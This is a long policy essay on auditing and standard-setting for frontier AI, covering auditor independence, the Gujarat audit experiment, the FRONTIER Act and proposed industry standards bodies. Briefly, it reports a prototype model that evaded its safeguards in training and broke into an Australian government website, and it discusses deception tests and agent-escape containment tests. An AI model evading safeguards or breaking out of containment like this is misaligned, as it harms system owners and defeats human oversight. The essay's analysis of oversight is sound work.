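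They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that heavy investment begins soon. In January they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage as one of the first level 1 audits. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable without revealing the redacted text.

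Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models or might audit developers, so they could benefit if demand for audits grew. They also know the work well and are candid about what auditors can't do yet.

Much of the paper is about what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, she might approve Alder's main product while the company runs a research model with fewer safeguards internally. Or she might find that customers' accounts are secure but miss that the model weights are not. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. In December 2025, they knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

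An audit can also go out of date within days, because a developer can change a filter or give a model a new tool at any time. The paper proposes certificates that lapse automatically when something important changes. Experts haven't yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as important.

Deeper access raises concerns about trade secrets, which also make it hard to copy the nuclear industry's peer inspections. Auditors could work on the company's premises and use monitored computers, as advisers do before a merger. Auditors also need to keep their questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

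### Who picks and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace her if she finds too many problems. The company doesn't have to threaten her, because she knows she could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. In AI, even an unpaid evaluator has a similar problem, because she needs the company's cooperation to see its next model.

This conflict weakens the incentive that makes certificates work. In the earlier example of a club, auditors caught half of the facilities that skipped the work, so a certificate worth more than $100,000 was enough to deter facilities from skipping it. If auditors find the same breaches but report only one in five, the chance of losing the certificate falls to 10%, and the certificate has to be worth more than $500,000 to have the same effect.

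Financial auditors have rules to limit the conflict. They often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. This limit would be hard to apply to an auditor that specializes in frontier AI. If an auditor's only clients were the six signatories of the White House Accord, and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their ties to AI companies and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company she audits. This excludes some of the most knowledgeable people, because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in its developers. The paper suggests that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for audits in place of the company being audited, but it recommends none of these options because there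 is little evidence about how well they work.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on this question comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution board. The system had strong formal safeguards, since the board could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably never taken the readings they reported.

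The researchers worked with the board on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
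- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

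To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent the back-checkers to some plants that still chose their own auditors. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they may have looked more believable than very low ones. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

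A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. This was a moderate reduction compared with how widely readings vary (which is what a standard deviation measures). The dirtiest plants improved most. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

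Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers could avoid the same conflict in a similar way, with a public body assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry. Cost would not be a serious obstacle, because a €1 million audit would take 0.005% of Alder's €20 billion annual turnover.

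Random assignment would need some adjustment for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they all measured the same kinds of pollution. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and an expert on deception may know little about biological weapons. Even so, a lottery among three or four qualified teams would stop Alder from picking the most lenient one.

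Back-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutant at the same place with the same technology. Two AI auditors can honestly disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, just as two careful researchers often disagreed about whether companies had kept their 2023 pledges. If pay depended on agreement, an auditor might report what she expected the second team to say. Back-checks would work better for containment and record-keeping, where the second team can try the same forbidden connection or read the same log. The second team would also need a saved copy of the system, because Alder might change its settings between visits.

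Better auditing changed the plants' behaviour because the pollution board acted on high readings. Auditors of frontier AI would need similar backing, as INPO's inspectors did.

### Laws on audits and auditors

Some of this is starting to appear in American law. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, which should prevent a developer from inviting outsiders only when it expects a good result. But if auditors measure a company against a safety framework it wrote for itself, they will have the same problem the state had with Alder and Birch, because vague promises are easier to keep.

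California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors. A registry can make it easier to identify an auditor and to notice when the same one has done several poor audits, but it can't show that an auditor is competent unless someone checks before listing them. SB 813 will create a system for recognising auditors with proven expertise, which comes closer to providing that check.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees, where it remained in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

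The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by doing more of the work after the original training. Its duties then depend on the developer's size over the previous three years, as BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarise them:

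- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would need an independent audit every year.
- For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It would also face continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether its safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risks.

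Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the federal government some of the power to act that mattered in Gujarat, but only in an emergency. The bill would also override state laws that impose new audit, risk disclosure and incident reporting duties on developers, so it might stop the Illinois audits before they begin.

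CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for third-party audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813 and a likely certifier under its first draft, welcomed the plan for a competitive marketplace of verifiers, from which it might benefit. The Gujarat results are a reason for caution about such a market, because auditors there competed on price and some seem to have saved money by not taking measurements. The federal bill includes conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, and Congress's audit office would monitor whether there were enough verifiers. If developers could still choose which verifier to hire, those rules would have to outweigh verifiers' incentive to be lenient.

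Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An auditor who arrives after a release may find a tidy explanation written after the fact. The sample cyber standard would help, because Alder would have recorded beforehand which results would delay the launch.

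### Who is qualified to audit under the Accord?

The White House Accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor or evaluator but sets no qualifications for the job. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the accord also doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to the controls it expects to pass. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and accept independent review of their work. She also points out that model experts and organisational auditors have different skills, and that neither group can assess everything.

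Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers have a commercial interest in the rules they propose. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and strict qualifications could exclude cheaper competitors along with careless ones. Their argument about undercutting is still sound, because Gujarat shows that prices can fall below the cost of doing the work properly. Rules that test what auditors can do would address the problem better than rules that favour a particular profession, which might exclude the small research groups that know frontier models best.

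### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedded" third-party evaluators, who would work inside the company instead of visiting occasionally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It isn't yet clear what either commitment has changed in practice.

An embedded evaluator could fill some of the gaps that periodic audits leave. She could watch a release decision as managers make it and notice a research model that never appears on a list of products. Level 3 audits depend on similar continuous access. But working beside the same people every day might lead her to share their assumptions. If Alder could choose her, direct her work or stop her from publishing, she would be closer to an employee than to an outside auditor. Her independence would be easier to trust if an outside body appointed her for a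 fixed term and she could take a serious finding to a regulator without Alder's permission.

### What full access can't settle

Even an auditor with full access to Alder's files, employees and models couldn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Nobody can yet work out everything a model can do from its weights, so she would have to rely on tests, and these might miss an ability that someone later draws out with a better method.

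She also couldn't be sure that she had seen everything. Alder might train another model on computers rented under a different name. Auditors can look for this by checking whether a company's declared work accounts for all the computing power it uses, but the check is technically difficult, and they first have to know which computers to count. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing would be missing, and clean security logs could mean either that nobody broke in or that the thief erased the evidence.

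Records of past decisions are also an uncertain guide to future ones. Alder may have delayed its last release by two weeks to repeat a test, when no competitor was close. The auditor can confirm the delay, but she can't know whether the same managers would wait again if Birch were about to launch a better model.

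## Should AI companies write their own standards?

Most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a standards body needs those companies' help. It is less clear how much control the companies should get in return. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that they would set up themselves. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but the companies' plan leaves out the government supervisor he proposed.

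### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called on the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI. The National reports that he stopped running Google's AI work in August, remains DeepMind's chair and plans to devote more time to policy.

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and that sets and enforces rules for its members. The AI version would work like this:

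1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not people can download it. All other models are exempt.
2. The developer of a Frontier-class model submits it for review up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is involved.
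4. Once the testing method has proved itself, a model has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the US.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness.

Industry would pay most of the cost, because the body would need first-rate specialists and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download and change. Hassabis expects the body to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult developers about the tests, but later it would write "held-out" tests, which developers don't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass.

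This is more definite than the White House Accord because it specifies which models to test, when to test them and what would eventually happen to a model that failed. However, it has no pass mark, and experts don't yet know enough to set one.

Thresholds that rise with the field could also let dangerous models through. Suppose the body sets its threshold at 50 points in 2027 and raises it to 80 in 2029. A new company could then release a 70-point model in 2029 without review, even though it is more capable than many models that needed review in 2027. That may be reasonable for cyberattacks if defenders have improved since then. It is harder to defend for biology, because a model that can help to design a pathogen doesn't become safer when its competitors score 90. To prevent this, the body could keep a separate, fixed threshold for each danger.

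The review also comes late, because a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before submitting it. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would apply earlier in development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess the risks of training and using models internally, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

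### How FINRA works, and where it has failed

FINRA's power over brokers comes from federal law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't simply leave. Members pay for FINRA through fees. Its staff inspect them, and it can fine or suspend firms and brokers, or expel them from the business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its new rules. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's staff do much of the routine work, but the SEC can correct them.

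FINRA's best-known failure was missing Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor had inspected his brokerage firm for years, but the fraud ran through his investment advice business, which was largely outside their jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction and also missed it, so government supervision doesn't guarantee competence. An AI body that reviewed models only before release could similarly miss problems in models that a company doesn't release.

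Courts have also limited what FINRA may do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that the US constitution probably forbids a private organisation to exercise so much power without supervision. For the same reason, a private AI body would probably need a public agency's backing to keep a model off the American market.

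The two industries also differ in size. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so most of them could individually leave or withhold their fees without endangering it. An AI body with only six members, such as the Accord's signatories, would depend heavily on each of them.

### The planned Standards Authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

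On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight at first. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government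 became more involved.

The Authority would have four main jobs:

- It would support outside testing of models before deployment.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would specify how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

These are sensible choices, because most of them don't require anyone to decide how much capability is too much. Experts already know enough to write requirements on some subjects, including incident reporting. Certification could fill the Accord's gap on auditors' qualifications. And if the Authority turned "rigorous testing" into a list of tasks, outsiders could tell much more easily who had broken a promise.

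In September, the planners still hadn't decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, and some of the planners thought it lacked the resources to keep up, but they hadn't agreed how to divide the work. They also hadn't settled who could join. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though any of them could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

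The planners had discussed candidates from both parties to lead it. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the planners considered Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. They had not yet approached some of these people, so the list is better evidence of the kind of leader the companies want than of who will accept. None of the six runs one of the three companies, but conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover ties like Christiano's seat on the foundation's board.

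As of December 2026, the Authority is best treated as a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in the autumn, but neither the three companies nor any major outlet appears to have confirmed it, and the launch window that The Information reported is still open. The companies could also set common standards through the Accord. People Matters reports that its signatories, who include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, agreed to meet regularly to do so. If those meetings produce the "minimum internal standards" that the signatories promised by the end of January 2027, a separate body for three of the six signatories might duplicate that work or have to absorb it.

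### Why the companies might write better standards

A company's engineers know which tests failed to predict what a model later did. Without that knowledge, an outside committee might write a requirement that sounds strict but reveals nothing about a model's abilities, such as a long list of exercises that every current model fails because it lacks a simple tool. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe people who can validly test frontier capabilities as the scarcest resource, and note that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

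Companies can also write standards faster. ISO takes at least 18 months to write a standard, while three companies that already run similar tests could agree on a common one in weeks. Soumen Mandal, an analyst quoted in People Matters, favours binding rules for potential harms in fields such as defence, healthcare and banking, and voluntary standards for fast-moving technical subjects in which regulators may lack expertise.

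Today an outside tester can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for that release alone. A standards body created by the developers could make access a condition of membership. It could also compare results from all its members, and might notice that three companies had each recorded the same odd failure and considered it unimportant.

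Each of these advantages depends on companies taking part in the process, but not on their controlling it. An engineer can explain to a public committee why a test is useless without having a vote on its replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal plan in which a regulator would set standards after considering industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent research, and could never lower them below a level already set. The regulator would keep much of the companies' expertise and could get access by law. It would find it harder to match their speed because it would have to consult people and answer court challenges. Hassabis's own plan also reduces the developers' role over time, since they would help with the first tests but have no part in the held-out ones.

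### Capture

Capture happens when a rule-maker comes to favour the interests of those it is meant to constrain. It doesn't require bribery or bad faith. Suppose the Authority must choose between two containment tests. Alder already passes the first and would need six months of engineering to pass the second. Alder's delegate sincerely believes the first is adequate, partly because her colleagues designed it. If most of the committee comes from companies like Alder, it chooses the first test without anyone acting improperly.

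Companies can capture a standards body by deciding what it measures as well as how strictly. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Its founders could choose benchmarks that a competitor's model would reach, subjecting that model to a month's review, or set the thresholds so high that their own cheaper models would not need assessment.

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he disputes who should write AI guardrails, who should have a say and whose interests they serve, but not the need for them. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has his own interest in how these questions are settled.

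In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown suits the company in the lead, so even if Amodei is sincere, he may propose the kind that harms Anthropic least.

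The companies' best practice may also not be good enough, even if they choose it without bias. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate. If he is right, a standard that combined the best current practices of all three companies would still fall short, and the companies writing it would be poorly placed to notice.

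The usual protection is to give outsiders a majority. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber those from the industry. A Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift and the board loses sight of public priorities. For instance, a professor who joins an AI board as an independent expert might later accept a research grant from Alder and still count as a public member. Annual disclosure and fixed terms would help, and so would publishing the votes, because outsiders could see whether the public members ever outvote the industry.

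### Costs for small and open-source developers

When Amodei asked for legislation in November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his argument that a large laboratory can bear the fixed costs of such requirements, especially if it sells only one family of models. He thinks the requirements would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use. The same objection applies to standards that AI companies write themselves.

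In an invented example, a full review costs €2 million. That is 0.01% of Alder's €20 billion revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns €10 million. If the start-up adapts its model for 50 customers and each version counts as a new model under the rules, the reviews would cost €100 million, ten times its revenue.

Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier answers most of this concern. The start-up would pay nothing unless its model reached the thresholds, and few models customised for businesses would. The exemption helps less with a small developer whose model does reach them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would spare such a company because it bases duties partly on a developer's revenue and spending, but a model's capacity to help with an attack doesn't depend on its developer's finances. It would be fairer to keep the test for every capable model and charge developers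 in proportion to their revenue.

Safety advocates reply to Sacks that smaller models also carry risks, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Open-source models also fit badly with the last step of Hassabis's plan. If testers find a critical weakness after release, Alder can change the model on its own servers that afternoon. An open-source developer can publish a corrected version but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The review before release therefore has to be stricter for open models to give the same protection. A committee of companies that sell closed models will be tempted to make it stricter than that, which is a good reason for Hassabis's open-source seats on the board.

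### Does a private body put off legislation?

Legislators under pressure to act can point to an industry body and wait to see how it does. Something like this may already have happened. The White House asked the three companies to find a consensus first, and they turned to a private body. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Congress was slow for other reasons too, including the November elections.

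The chemical industry's Responsible Care began partly as a way to avoid regulation and did little, while the nuclear industry's institute had a strong regulator behind it throughout. A private body could therefore do some good if it works under a law, but some harm if it replaces one.

The three companies don't all want the same relationship between the two. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law and stop states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would also strengthen CAISI. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He argued in November that universal compliance requires legislation, because one company breaking a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed outsiders would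 run the tests, and a company that met every requirement could still be sued for harm it caused. His plan is less generous to developers than Dean Ball's proposed safe harbour, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic supports private standards only to keep the government away.

Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A standards body founded by AI companies is unlikely to recommend such a ban, whatever its engineers find. Whether to build these systems at all is a political decision, and a technical committee that writes rules for building them should not appear to have made it.

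### Competition law

Competition law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing in private how they will make and release their products, but American law makes some room for standards. Under a 2004 statute, courts weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against any harm to competition, and a body that has notified the authorities pays only for the damage it caused instead of the usual three times that amount.

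This protection has two limits that matter for the Authority. It covers only bodies that have the five qualities the Office of Management and Budget expects, such as openness and balance, so a group of three companies that chose its own members might not qualify. It also covers only the standards body itself, not the companies that take part in it.

In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society behind the American boiler code liable for what its volunteers had done in its name. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of its executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices. He helped draft an inquiry to the committee and its official reply, which suggested that a design like a rival's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply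 to customers, and the rival, Hydrolevel, sued. An AI standards body with delegates from Alder and Birch could face a similar suit from an open-source developer whose model it called unsafe.

The Hydrolevel case is a warning to the companies but partly reassuring for everyone else, because it shows that an excluded competitor can challenge its exclusion in court. But the suit took about seven years, and an AI company might not survive that long.

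The legal risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. Using a common method to test whether AI agents can escape a network doesn't restrict any company's output. Hassabis would go much further and let the body he proposes coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Agreeing to release less and to release it later is close to what a cartel does, even when the purpose is safety. Amodei has sought an antitrust waiver for cooperation between laboratories. A waiver could free companies to share safety findings they now withhold, but a broad one would remove the protection that Hydrolevel relied on. A narrower waiver could cover only specified subjects such as containment and security, expire after a year or two, and require the companies to give officials a record of every meeting.

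### Should each company answer for its own products?

None of these difficulties arise if companies don't write standards together. Zuckerberg and Huang, who opposed the supervised body, want each company to be responsible for its own products. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), Huang told the September gathering at Dumfries House that safe deployment is each company's responsibility, not a matter for a coordinated pause. Days later he said that if laboratories can't make their models safe, they should be shut down.

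Letting each company set its own standards has advantages. There is no committee to capture, small companies pay no fees, and competitors have no reason to meet. A company can also try a method that a committee would have rejected. Both men's arguments also match their commercial interests, since Meta has less reason than Google to accept a standard that Google helped to write, and Nvidia sells chips to rival AI companies.

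The weakness is that "answering for" a product usually means paying for harm after it has happened. In the earlier examples, Alder ignored any damage greater than it could afford to pay, and it skipped tests when it expected Birch to skip them. Shutting a laboratory down would be a far stronger sanction, but someone would first have to decide that its models weren't safe enough, and they would need a standard to do that.

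### Five questions for the designers

The Council on Foreign Relations authors think a body modeled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but they want its designers to settle five questions before it opens. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body.

*Independence* comes first, because industry money creates a conflict of interest, as it did with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another, and agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. With a single AI body, Alder could not shop around. It could still threaten to cut its contribution, unless the law made it pay.

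The FINRA model offers no guidance on national security, because inspecting a broker has never produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A test that shows how an AI model breaks into power stations is such an asset, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If the intelligence agencies take over the body, it will lose the public protections it should have. But if it avoids secret work, dangerous capabilities may go unexamined until an adversary discovers them.

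*Legitimacy* is a problem abroad and at home. Allied governments will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. The public will not trust one that studies only what companies and security agencies fear, and leaves out jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding those subjects could slow the body's work, because each brings disputes about values like those that slowed ISO's committees.

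*Access and talent* belong together, since testing a model takes both access to it and expertise. The last question, *measurement*, is the hardest, and no choice of board members will resolve it. Tests and certificates soon go out of date, and testers often report results without stating how uncertain they are.

As reported, the planned Authority would make progress on only one or two of these. Its founders could guarantee access to their own models, and they can afford good staff. But without a public supervisor, it would start with less independence and legitimacy than FINRA.

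### Separating the rules from the tests

The Council on Foreign Relations paper's main recommendation is to split the work into specification, infrastructure and evaluation, and to fund the three separately from the start. In Alder's containment test, the specification is the text that says agents must not be able to leave the network. The infrastructure is the software and simulated network that testers use. The evaluation is the team's attempt to get out and its report on what happened.

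A company that pays for the specification, the simulated test network and the evaluation team can weaken the result through any of them. It can ask for a looser specification, leave the hardest cases out of the simulated network, or replace a strict team. Someone who sees only the final certificate can't tell which of these happened. When different organisations do the work, an evaluator can say publicly that the specification is too weak without criticising her own employer.

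Under the proposal, industry money could pay for shared infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, the consortium that writes benchmarks. The specification must have neutral funding, and "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the process". This strict rule is probably affordable, because the specification is both the part that most needs protection from industry influence and the cheapest part to fund. Writing it mostly takes salaries and meetings, while large-scale testing needs expensive computing power.

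Someone would still have to provide the neutral money. A government can cut a budget when it dislikes a result, and a charitable foundation's fortune may have come from technology shares. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be steadier because they couldn't withhold it, and a central fund helped to make auditors honest in Gujarat. Using the levy to pay for the specification would break the rule that this money must be neutral, because it would come from AI companies. But the levy may still be safer than a grant that a donor can decline to renew, provided that Parliament or Congress sets it and companies have no say in how it is spent.

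Separation also makes it harder to share knowledge. The people who run tests learn which requirements are ambiguous, so the three groups would need a routine way to pass on what they learn. But the split suits company engineers well. They could build the tools, where their knowledge is most valuable and bias is easiest to detect, and comment publicly on the standard's text, which other people would decide.

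### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they will deliver them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete on cost and method. The government focuses on supervising them and can withdraw the licence of any that fails. Ball's plan for private governance is similar, but companies could decline to take part in it.

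| | Who writes the rules? | Who supervises? | Can a developer stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC's approval for most rules | The SEC | Only by leaving the business |
| Hassabis's proposal | One body, which at first consults developers | The federal government | At first; later only by staying out of the US market |
| Planned Authority | The Authority, by a process not yet decided | No government, as reported | Apparently, since no law requires it to join |
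| Regulatory markets | Several licensed private regulators | The government that licenses them | No, but it can choose its regulator |

Competition gives regulators a reason to improve their methods. A regulator that tested containment in two days instead of ten, without making the test any easier, could win customers from a slower one. A single body like FINRA has no such pressure, and if it writes a bad rule, the whole industry follows it.

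Competition also brings back the problem with credit ratings, because a regulator can attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice this and act. That could work well where failures are frequent. For self-driving cars, for example, officials could set a maximum number of crashes per million miles and see within months which regulator's customers exceeded it.

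For catastrophes, evidence that a regulator is too lenient would arrive far too late. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1% per company per year, and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. If each supervises five companies for ten years, or 50 company-years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of seeing no disasters (0.999^50), and the lenient one still has a 61% chance (0.99^50). The lenient regulator would charge less, and after a decade the government would most likely have seen no disasters under either.

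The government could instead judge regulators by near-misses and by its own surprise tests. For example, it could plant a violation at Alder and record whether Alder's regulator finds it. Officials would then need people who could create such tests, and they would have to draw them from the same small pool of specialists that every other regulatory design depends on.

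## Can standards bind companies across borders?

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training, broke into an Australian government website for health statistics and reached a section that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the model saw no sensitive personal data. Because the model was still in training, a rule about products on sale in Australia would not have covered it.

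A national rule affects a foreign developer mainly through the developer's sales in that country. Suppose Australia provides 2% of Alder's €20 billion turnover, or €400 million a year, and requires a month of extra tests before a model goes on sale there. Delaying the launch worldwide would cost Alder about €83 million, as in the earlier example. Delaying only the Australian launch would cost it under €2 million, if it lost customers there at the same rate. People in other countries would then be using the model before the extra tests were finished.

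Alder can't split a rule about training in this way, because each model has only one training run. It must either change how it contains its agents or give up €400 million a year. However, this threat doesn't affect a developer without Australian customers, even though its agents could break into an Australian website just as easily.

Governments also worry that strict rules will drive investment away. Australia wants to attract data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a huge one outside Sydney. Countries face incentives like those in the game between Alder and Birch. Each country may prefer that they all require careful testing, but one that acts alone could lose jobs or get new models later than its neighbours. A common standard reduces that risk if enough countries adopt it.

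### How a standard spreads

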